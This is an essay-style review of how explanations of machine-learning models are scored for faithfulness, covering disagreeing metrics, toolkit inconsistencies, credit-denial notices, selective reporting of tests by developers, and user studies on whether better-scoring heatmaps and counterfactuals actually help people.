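Which words score best also depends on the length of the rationale. Among two-word rationales, {*a*, *b*} has the best comprehensiveness, at 0.3, even though it omits *c*, the best single word on that measure. The rationales {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} have the best sufficiency, at 0.

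Changing a test's settings can also reverse its ranking. When the tester removes one word at a time, the attribution (0, 0, 0.1) has an infidelity of 0 and ranks above (0.15, 0.15, 0.1), which has an infidelity of 0.015. When the tester removes *a* and *b* together, the second attribution ranks higher because it predicts the fall of 0.3 exactly and has no error, while the first predicts no fall and has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. If the tester mixes the two kinds of removal, the second attribution ranks higher once joint removals make up more than a seventh of all removals.

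Shanklin and colleagues prove a more general result with one model of four features, whose full input scores 20. They compare three attributions and use the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
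| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on a different test. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows only that such reversals are possible, not how common they are with real networks.

### Do the scores hold up on a real network?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues trained a network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and explained its output on all 10,000 test images. They used four attribution methods and, for comparison, an edge detector, which ignores the network. They applied three measures. Two were deletion tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important. The third was the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in the network's score when they replaced that pixel alone. They ran each measure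 with two kinds of replacement pixels, the average colour of the dataset and random colours.

To judge the measures, they borrowed statistics from psychological testing, treating each image as an examiner who ranks the methods. Krippendorff's alpha shows how far the examiners agree:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means it is random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for removing the most important pixels first and replacing them with the average colour. This value fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the test had ranked low fairly consistently.

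A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the measure is flawed, because one method may explain frogs better and another ships. But when Tomsett's team replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average, alpha fell from 0.48 to 0.22, although the network, images and heatmaps were the same. At least some of the inconsistency therefore comes from the test. The averages over 10,000 images were precise, so the overall ranking of methods would probably hold for more images of the same kind. The ranking is much less useful for deciding which heatmap to trust for a single image, as a doctor looking at one X-ray needs to do.

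The order of removal mattered even more. When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method was either SHAP or gradient × input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value), depending on the removal rule. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best under both rules, and gradient × input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. An edge detector gives little importance to areas of even colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP and gradient × input also give negative values to pixels that count against the predicted class, so the test removes those pixels first. Removing them should raise the score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the score could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its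 confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than random removal.

The team studied only one network and one dataset, so they present their results as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable and recommend that others run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of these checks to newer measures and points out that reliability is necessary for a valid test but does not guarantee one. For example, a measure that gave the same ranking for every image would have a perfect alpha but would be worthless.

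### Benchmarks and toolkits

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared five measures of faithfulness on a wider range of models, using 5,000 photographs and a collection of film reviews. The first was the deletion score when the most important features are removed first. The second was the gap between that deletion curve and the curve when the least important features are removed first. The third was infidelity. The fourth compared a method's attribution for one model with the average of its attributions for several models. The fifth used label-reversing patches painted on the images as planted ground truth.

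Their results for one image network, ResNet-50, show that which method scores best can depend on the choice of measure. SmoothGrad, the third method in the table, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first (higher is better) | 0.628 | **0.709** | 0.701 | 0.599 |
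| Gap between the two curves (higher is better) | **0.424** | 0.377 | 0.369 | 0.008 |
| Agreement across models (higher is better) | **0.835** | 0.812 | 0.820 | – |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 2.496 | 2.373 | **2.323** | 3.015 |
| Planted patches (higher is better) | **1.000** | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.078 |

The measures agree that all three methods beat random pixels, wherever the table has a random score. They disagree about which method is best, where the differences are often small. Deletion alone barely separates Grad-CAM from random pixels, while the gap between the curves separates them clearly.

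Li and colleagues also calculated how the measures correlate across all combinations of model and method. When the sign of infidelity is reversed so that a higher score is better on every measure, the three highest correlations are 0.59 between infidelity and agreement across models, 0.58 between agreement across models and the gap, and 0.44 between the gap and infidelity. The other seven lie between −0.17 and 0.37. Even deletion and the gap have a correlation of only 0.29, although the deletion score is one of the two quantities used to calculate the gap.

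Li's team suggest that infidelity, the gap and agreement across models could substitute for one another. That seems optimistic, because a correlation of 0.59 means one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Agreement across models can also be high when explanations are unfaithful. An edge detector would get a perfect score because it draws the same map for every network.

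Sometimes even two versions of the same measure give different numbers. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, calculated infidelity for one image of a handwritten digit with the original code and with three software toolkits, using the default settings each time:

| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
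| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The values differ by factors of thousands because the toolkits change the input in different ways by default. All four toolkits rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between the methods' values differ. GradientShap is close to the plain gradient in Captum but much closer to Integrated Gradients in the other three. Le and colleagues conclude that comparisons within one toolkit are still useful, but that numbers from different toolkits should not be compared directly. The stable ranking is encouraging, though the test covered only three methods and one image.

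More recent work has found similar problems. *Back to the Baseline* argues from theory and examples that rankings based on deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to the removal rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), whom Shanklin and colleagues quote, concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Chan and colleagues instead check measures by counting how often each one gives a better score to a faithful explanation than to a random one. This comes closer to testing validity, but researchers need an explanation they already have reason to think is faithful.

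### Faulty instruments or different questions?

One interpretation of this evidence is that the measures are poor. If two thermometers in the same room show 15 and 25 degrees, at least one is inaccurate. On this reading, researchers should fix the measures or find out which one is right.

Shanklin's team think the disagreement usually has another source. People can read the same heatmap or list of words as several claims about the model, and different tests check different claims. If that is the source, we shouldn't expect the tests to agree.

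The common form in which they rewrite the tests makes the differences visible. They call its three parts the *comparisons* (the altered inputs), the *assessment* (the rule for which responses support the explanation) and the *aggregation* (the way the results become one number). Four tests from the three-word example look like this:

| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
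| Comprehensiveness | The review without the rationale | A large fall in the score is good | None needed, as there is one result |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A high remaining score is good | None needed, as there is one result |
| Infidelity | The review after random changes | The fall should match the forecast | Average |
| Bhatt's correlation | The review without random sets of words | Pairs each fall with the sum of the attributions | Correlation |

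The scheme shows exactly where two tests differ. The deletion score of Samek and colleagues uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness and differs only in its comparisons, because it removes progressively larger sets of features. The reversal between (0, 0, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.1) also came only from the comparisons, since the infidelity formula stayed the same.

When the team rewrote eight published tests in this form, each rewritten version ranked explanations exactly as the original did. They argue that the tests therefore define different quantities rather than measuring the same quantity inaccurately. They also reject the idea that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness. All eight tests judge accuracy against the model's own responses, but they differ over what an explanation implies about those responses.

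This last conclusion depends partly on how Shanklin's team built their scheme. The scheme allows only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so it isn't surprising that the tests share that standard. The team mention another view, that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation, but a test based on that view would not fit their scheme.

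Their reading does explain the reversals on the three-word review. One rationale alone is nearly enough for the model's prediction, and removing one word from the other lowers the model's score. Huang and Chan similarly treat the two as separate strengths, using their corrected curves to see whether an attribution method finds a compact set of words that is enough for the prediction or broader evidence that the prediction depends on.

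This reading also changes what the edge detector's success means. If its map shows which areas the network can do without, the map may be roughly right, even though the edge detector never used the network. The map looks absurd only as an account of how the network works.

But not all the disagreement between tests arises because they ask different questions. The toolkits that Le's team compared all include a measure called infidelity, yet someone who reads "infidelity: 5,735" in a paper can't tell which changes to the input produced that score. Different questions also don't easily explain why random colours made the rankings in Tomsett's study so much less consistent from image to image. The random choice of colours probably adds noise, as Tomsett's team suggest. Shanklin's team leave open whether a removal rule is part of the question or only a means of answering it, and think this may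 depend on the case. If the aim is to estimate what the network would do without a region of an image, two ways of filling that region that give different answers are both imperfect estimates of the same thing.

### The reasons for refusing credit

"Faithful" can mean several things, and the use of an explanation may determine which meaning matters. Shanklin's team applies this idea to US lending law. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error.

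Nair and colleagues, at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose the reasons given in the notice when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They group related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compare the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. They then divide the difference between the model's scores for the two profiles among the factors, using a version of the Shapley value, the idea behind SHAP. This method switches the factors from one profile to the other in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

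Shanklin's team show that this procedure ranks notices exactly as one faithfulness test does. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the score with the fraction of the notice's reasons that were in each group. They ask whether the setting justifies two of the test's design choices.

It is fairly clear that the reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualifies, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The official interpretation supports this choice but does not require it. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The procedure allows a borderline reference, but Nair's team illustrate it with a stronger one, at the favourable 75th percentile on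 every input.

Factors that act together are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin's team, a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
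| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons, chosen by Shapley share, lists missed payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would help the applicant more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

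Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't solve the problem. The notice would list credit history and credit use, but fixing both would lower the applicant's risk score by only 4, because both fixes remove the same penalty. Fixing the two factors on the Shapley notice would lower it by 5.5. The most helpful pair is missed payments and either of the interacting factors, which would lower it by 7. So three plausible rules produce three different notices. Also, when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, both have an individual effect of zero, as with *a* and *b* in the review.

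Either rule is compatible with the law, which requires no particular method and doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin's team conclude that the Shapley ranking has the advantage of dividing a joint effect fairly, but that the aim of directing applicants to changes that matter can count against it. They say a lender who uses the ranking should explain why fair division ought to come first. They leave the test's assessment and aggregation to future work. The case suggests that a specific use can rule out some tests and still leave more than one.

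### Choosing the test that favours a method

When several tests are defensible, a developer can report the one that makes a method look best. In the ResNet-50 results, Grad-CAM ranks first on the gap between the curves, Integrated Gradients on deletion, and SmoothGrad on infidelity, so the inventor of each could truthfully claim first place. If two methods were equally good and five tests ranked them independently at random, both would win at least one test in 30 of the 32 possible outcomes. Real tests overlap, so the figure would be lower, but a developer can also vary the removal rule, the number of features and the toolkit. The stakes are higher outside research. Shanklin's team cite the concern that companies can use this freedom to select explanations that are hard for the people affected to contest.

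A researcher who thinks of importance as "what happens when I remove this" may, without any dishonesty, build both the method and the test on that idea. LIME explains a prediction by running the model on many partly masked inputs. Li's team note that it resembles the removal measures on which it scores well, although it also did well on other measures. The edge rankings for graph networks that did best under their own removal rule also had the advantage of resembling their test.

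Some methods directly optimise test scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes one that optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Its main measure of faithfulness is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Guo and colleagues (2025) combine ten measures to train a program that produces explanations.

Optimising an explanation for a test is reasonable if the test measures what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know which pixels lower the score fastest when replaced should search for those pixels. But a good result then mainly shows that the search worked, and is little evidence that the explanation is accurate in other ways. The search may also find pixels whose replacement lowers the score because the altered image is unlike the network's training data.

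It is sensible to check a method with tests it was not optimised for. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two removal rules and measures how the attributions respond to noise and to scrambled weights. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which presents a method that learns to rank image regions, averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. Averaging makes it harder for a method to score well just because one fill suits it, but it can also hide a bad failure with one fill.

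Developers could also commit to a test before seeing the results, as the Eindhoven researchers did with their user study. They would have to specify the comparisons, the removal rule, the number of features and the models, along with the toolkit version and settings that Le's team want every paper to report. However, this is hard to enforce for a test that takes an afternoon to run, because nobody else can know whether the developer had already run it. It would be more convincing if an independent group ran the comparison on models the developer had not seen.

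Tomsett's team and Le's team both advise using several measures, which makes selective reporting easier to spot. But the number of measures can mislead. Li's team average their five measures with equal weights, and three of the five correlate with one another, so whatever those three share has the most influence on the average. More measures may not add information either. When Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict people's ratings of counterfactuals, adding measures did not reliably improve the predictions.

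Reporting the results separately is therefore better, as is choosing the main test based on how the explanation will be used. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether its network would still report a fracture without the highlighted region should give most weight to a deletion test. If it wants to know whether that region alone would be enough for the same diagnosis, it should use a sufficiency test.

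## Do explanations that score better help people more?

An explanation helps someone only if they learn something usable from it. According to Baer and colleagues, the explanation must accurately reflect the model, and that accuracy must lead to understanding. A deletion curve or a test with scrambled weights checks at most whether the explanation reflects the model. For example, a heatmap might correctly mark the strip of bone that a fracture-detection network used, but a doctor might still not see which feature of the strip mattered.

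This makes it hard to interpret a study whose scores and human results don't match. The score may have failed to measure faithfulness, which is quite possible given how often the tests disagree, or it may have measured faithfulness correctly and more faithful explanations didn't help people. To tell which, researchers need explanations whose accuracy they know without running a test.

### Heatmaps of known accuracy

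The Eindhoven experiment, in which 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions, met this condition because the researchers drew the heatmaps themselves. The simulated AI classified curves of 200 points that rose and fell at random. To each curve, the researchers added either a peak or a dip, 30 points wide, at a random position. The AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added dip in Class B. The random part of the curve had bumps of about the same size, so the added peak or dip was hard to find by eye.

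The heatmap showed where the added part was, but not whether it was a peak or a dip. Participants didn't know the rule, so they had to work out that they should check which way the curve bent in the highlighted stretch.

The researchers made heatmaps less accurate by sliding the highlighted region sideways, keeping its colours and smoothness the same. One group saw heatmaps centred on the added peak or dip, and the other three groups saw heatmaps that overlapped with it by 85%, 70% or 55%. These shifts are fairly small. A 70% overlap means the region moved by 9 of the 200 points, which would give an intersection over union of 0.54.

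Everyone first predicted which class the AI would choose for each of 20 training curves and saw the AI's choice after each prediction. They then made predictions for 20 test curves without feedback. Half of the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Average accuracy on the test | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
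|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy clearly mattered over the whole range. The 70% and 55% groups did significantly worse than the 100% group, by 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points. The 85% group did 6.6 points worse than the 100% group, but this comparison was inconclusive. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be large or zero. The 70% group did significantly worse than the 85% group, by 8.1 points. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the team could rule out a loss of 10 points, which equals two extra mistakes in 20 trials.

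Baer and colleagues think these results point to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. The fact that accuracy levelled off at the low end is weak evidence for this, because the 70% group was already only 4.4 points above guessing and could hardly have fallen by another 10.

The averages also don't show how split the participants were. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others stayed near chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The less accurate heatmaps seem mainly to have reduced how many people worked out what to do.

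Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of the 51 could name the rule when asked what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of those last 11 may have learned to match shapes to classes without being able to put it into words.

In the 85% group, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them got 16 or more curves right. A slightly shifted heatmap may make the rule harder to apply, even for someone who knows it, because the highlighted stretch includes part of a neighbouring bump. The researchers think some of the mismatch may instead arise because short written answers are hard to classify.

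The experiment achieved this control by not using a real model or explanation method, and it tested only one simple rule on one kind of data. The heatmaps were wrong in only one way, whereas a real method might miss half the evidence or highlight several places at once. The participants were lay people with at least a bachelor's degree. Every group saw a heatmap, so the results can't show whether a bad heatmap is useless or worse than none.

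Most developers also don't report the overlap. If a new method improves a deletion score by 0.05, nobody knows whether this is more like going from 70% to 85% or from 99% to 100%.

### Earlier studies with images

Earlier researchers mostly took existing heatmap methods, scored them by computation, and checked whether people did better with the methods that scored well. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people classify ordinary photographs and identify dog breeds with an AI's help. The computed scores correlated poorly with how well the person and the AI did together. Heatmaps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images, and on the dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

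Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people in three scenarios. Participants studied heatmaps together with the AI's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images, a design closer to the Eindhoven experiment. Each method's usefulness varied widely between scenarios. According to Baer and colleagues, there was no clear link between faithfulness scores and correct predictions, and on some datasets people did worse with the higher-scoring methods. They also describe a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods using computed scores, objective tasks and people's own reports. Which method came out best depended on the kind of evidence used.

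Baer and colleagues point out several confounds that weaken these studies as evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter to users. Nguyen's participants often answered correctly when the heatmap marked the wrong place, probably because they recognised what was in the photograph. The methods also differed in appearance, complexity and how much of the image they highlighted. If the more faithful heatmaps were also more cluttered, the clutter could have cancelled out the benefit. The scores were often close, too, so there may have been little difference in faithfulness to notice.

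The studies are stronger evidence against the common practice of picking the heatmap method with the best score than against faithfulness itself. A developer who does this makes the same comparison as the researchers, with the same confounds, and the results give little reason to expect that users will do better with the chosen method.

The effect is easier to see when an explanation is plainly wrong. Colin's experiments included heatmaps that had nothing to do with the AI. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of heatmap studies, people who saw these heatmaps predicted the AI's behavior less accurately than people who saw none, and real heatmaps were more helpful than the unrelated ones.

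Baer and colleagues cite three further experiments that compared correct explanations with wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar effect with written explanations of architectural styles, and their participants also did worse when they later did the task on their own. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar effect with logic puzzles. All three experiments measured how well people did with the AI's help, not how well they understood the AI, so the wrong explanations may have hurt performance by changing how much people trusted it.

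### Counterfactuals and what people think of them

Liedeker and colleagues compared computed measures of counterfactuals with people's opinions rather than their performance. They chose 85 counterfactuals from their mushroom, obesity and heart disease datasets. Each of 167 people recruited online rated 12 of them, each shown as a table with the original case next to the altered one. Participants answered five questions on a four-point scale, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and detailed enough. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall rating.

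They then compared the ratings with seven measures. Five appeared earlier: sparsity, proximity, closeness, the oracle score and completeness. The other two are *diversity*, which is high when the changed features are unrelated to each other, and the *trust score*, which is high when the counterfactual is much nearer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. Its correlation was 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six scores were smaller than 0.1.

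The pattern also changed with the dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity instead correlated positively with ratings, as did the trust score and completeness (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with any rating.

Liedeker's team conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. This is uncertain because the scale they describe runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, higher numbers are worse ratings and the preferences were the opposite. The finding that the measures are inconsistent holds either way.

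With 25 or 30 counterfactuals in each dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Liedeker's team reply that a measure with a correlation below 0.3 would have little practical use as a substitute for asking people, which seems fair.

Other features of the study may have lowered the correlations, though. Participants agreed little in their ratings of the same counterfactual, and no measure can predict ratings that are mostly noise. All the counterfactuals also came from one method, which looks for realistic changes close to the original case, so they may have been too similar for the measures to distinguish.

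The researchers tested whether the measures predicted people's ratings better together, trying all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model. Most of the results were worse than predicting the average rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best combination accounted for 33% of the variation, but this was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 counterfactuals, so it may be largely due to chance.

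All 85 counterfactuals were valid, so the study can't show whether people prefer faithful explanations. It mostly tests measures of brevity and plausibility, and a weak correlation with people's opinions is more direct evidence against those measures than it would be against a deletion score.

### Ratings and performance

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them, so the ratings don't show that the measures are useless. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested both what people thought of explanations and whether the explanations helped them. They gave explanations of two networks to 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

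In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples of the network's output and then predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the *counterfactual simulation* test, they saw a case and the network's output, and predicted what the network would do with an edited version of the case. The researchers balanced the cases so that nobody could succeed just by giving the true answer.

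Tests of five kinds of explanation showed a clear gain in only two comparisons. LIME raised people's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the income task, where the average without explanations was 70.7%. An explanation that showed the most similar typical case raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, from an average of 63.1%.

Even these gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, which group the same answers once by dataset and once by type of test. About one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the explanations had no effect. Participants also answered each question a second time after seeing the explanations, so practice alone may have helped them.

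The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the income task and 3.8 points on the reviews, and neither gain was significant. Overall, the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with an estimated change of between −2.9 and 5.2 points in the chance of a correct answer. As Hase and Bansal say, this doesn't prove that there is no connection.

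A more direct way to test ratings is to give some people deliberately empty explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming a Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone learned the best age, which came from an online calculator. One group got no explanation. Another got placebic (empty) explanations, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third got "actionable" explanations, for example that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments.

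On ten further cases without help, people who had read actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who had read placebic (empty) explanations and 2.87 for those who had read none. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, but it did significantly better than the group with no explanation only on a second measure, the bonus people earned for accuracy. The placebic group was still as satisfied with the AI as the actionable group, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

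The same team's chess study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had a similar result. An actionable explanation would point out that a move attacks the king and a rook at once, while a placebic one would only say that the move is the best. People who had read actionable explanations scored higher on later puzzles than people who had read placebic ones, but the ratings showed no significant differences. This evidence is weaker, because the team discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, and a real difference in ratings may have gone undetected.

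In the chess study, how the groups compared also depended on when researchers measured performance. During practice, while the program was recommending moves, the placebic group did significantly better than the group with no explanations. On the later puzzles, without recommendations, the placebic group had the lowest average of the three.

In the pension study, however, ratings were related to performance. People who thought the explanations had helped them made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), as did people who were satisfied with the practice (−0.39). Shymanski and colleagues think that people give better ratings when they are doing well, whatever explanation they received. If so, a high rating may depend more on how well the user is doing than on the quality of the explanation.

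The Eindhoven results fit this. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group did little better than guessing. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but in most cases hardly at all when they weren't. People seem least able to judge an explanation when it is inaccurate, which is when their judgement would be most useful.

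### Effects on decisions

Someone who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions with it. A doctor might learn exactly when a fracture-detection model will output "fracture" and still not know when to overrule it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End*, by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, cites a meta-analysis of what it describes as 370 studies, in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of AI-assisted decisions. The meta-analysis appears to be *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, where 370 is the number of effect sizes. An effect size is one measured difference, and a single experiment can supply several, so the number of studies is presumably smaller.

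The finding is still important, but it shows only that the average benefit of having an explanation was too small or too variable to detect across experiments that differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It comes from comparing results with and without explanations, not more faithful explanations with less faithful ones, so it can't show whether better scores would lead to better decisions.

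There seems to be room for improvement. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same meta-analysis, covers 1,955 effect sizes. People with an AI's help did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 cases where researchers also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. An explanation that showed people when to follow the AI and when to ignore it could in principle close that gap.

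The largest possible gain depends on the decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Without any information about the individual patient, ordering a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so the best choice is always to do nothing, which is worth 0.5. A doctor who always knew whether the patient had the disease would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so no explanation, however faithful, could improve the doctor's decisions by more than 0.2 on average.

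Real patient data do not fully reveal the truth. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use hospital records and chest X-rays, and again set the value of doing nothing at 0.5. They estimate that an ideal decision-maker could gain about 0.12 from everything known about each patient.

They also prove that an explanation adds nothing for such an ideal decision-maker. A program computes the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction. Someone who already has both, and knows exactly how they relate to the disease, has all the information the explanation could contain. An explanation can therefore help only because real people don't extract everything from the data. For example, a heatmap can help a tired resident notice a crack that is already visible in the X-ray.

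On this account, an explanation's value depends on what the user would otherwise have missed, which a faithfulness score can't measure. The same heatmap could help a resident who overlooks faint cracks but be worthless to a specialist who sees them at once.

### What the scores leave out

How useful an explanation is also depends on the question the user is trying to answer. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or surviving. They asked 100 people to identify a program's goal from an explanation. With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who read a sentence stating the program's next move were right 28.7% of the time. The sentence described the program's behaviour, but one move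 rarely reveals a goal. People who watched a video of the program in a similar situation during training were right 53.0% of the time.

Heatmaps have a related weakness, since they show which parts of the input influenced the model but not which features of those parts mattered. In that study, people with heatmaps were right only 22.5% of the time. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps which of two concepts mattered more to an image network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

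People also interpret explanations through their prior knowledge and expectations. One of the goals in the Ms. Pac-Man study was to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants who read the next move chose this goal 86 times and survival 144 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe a program is trying to survive. Someone reading a heatmap may similarly assume that a medical network relies on signs of disease, and interpret the highlighted areas as those signs.

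Judging explanations by their scores assumes that users look at what the explanations point to. In the Eindhoven study, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap when asked what pattern the AI used, for example writing that the AI focused on the hot areas. They may never have examined the curve underneath, and a more accurate heatmap would not have helped them.

Users also need time. People who spent longer on the Ms. Pac-Man questions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.33, though they may have been trying harder. Brevity scores are meant to capture the effort an explanation takes, but the number of features or rules is a crude measure of it. *XALIGN* cites Lage and colleagues' finding that cognitive complexity predicted people's performance better than model size alone.

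Finally, an explanation can change how much people rely on the AI. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced this overreliance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* describes several experiments that compared heatmaps with a number showing the AI's confidence, and the heatmaps did worse in most of them. In one, people who saw confidence scores agreed with the AI more when it was more confident, but people who saw heatmaps did not. A heatmap can get an excellent deletion score even when it explains a wrong diagnosis that a doctor should reject.

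### Is faithfulness at least necessary?

A common reply to these results, made in *XALIGN*, is that faithfulness is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. On this view, failing function-level tests is a reason not to use an explanation, but passing them does not show that it will help anyone.

There is strong evidence that faithful explanations don't always help people. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps in Eindhoven, 28 got fewer than 16 of the 20 test curves right. In Jabbour's study, a biased AI misled clinicians even when the explanations highlighted the irrelevant evidence it relied on.

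The claim that explanations must be faithful to help people has weaker support. The support is strongest when the user's task is to predict what the model will do. People did little better than guessing with heatmaps that overlapped with the true feature by 70% or less, and Colin's participants did worse with heatmaps unrelated to the AI than with none. Even for this task, an explanation doesn't have to be perfect. The group with 85% overlap averaged 62.5%, and a third of its members named the rule. Filtering out bad explanations requires a cut-off, and no study has yet shown which deletion or infidelity score is too poor for users.

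For other tasks, an explanation can help without being faithful. In the chess study, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Telling a learner that a move attacks two pieces is useful because it is true of the position, even if the chess program chose the move for some other reason. Similarly, a heatmap that marked the femoral neck on every X-ray could remind a trainee to check a place where hips often break, although it would reveal nothing about the network.

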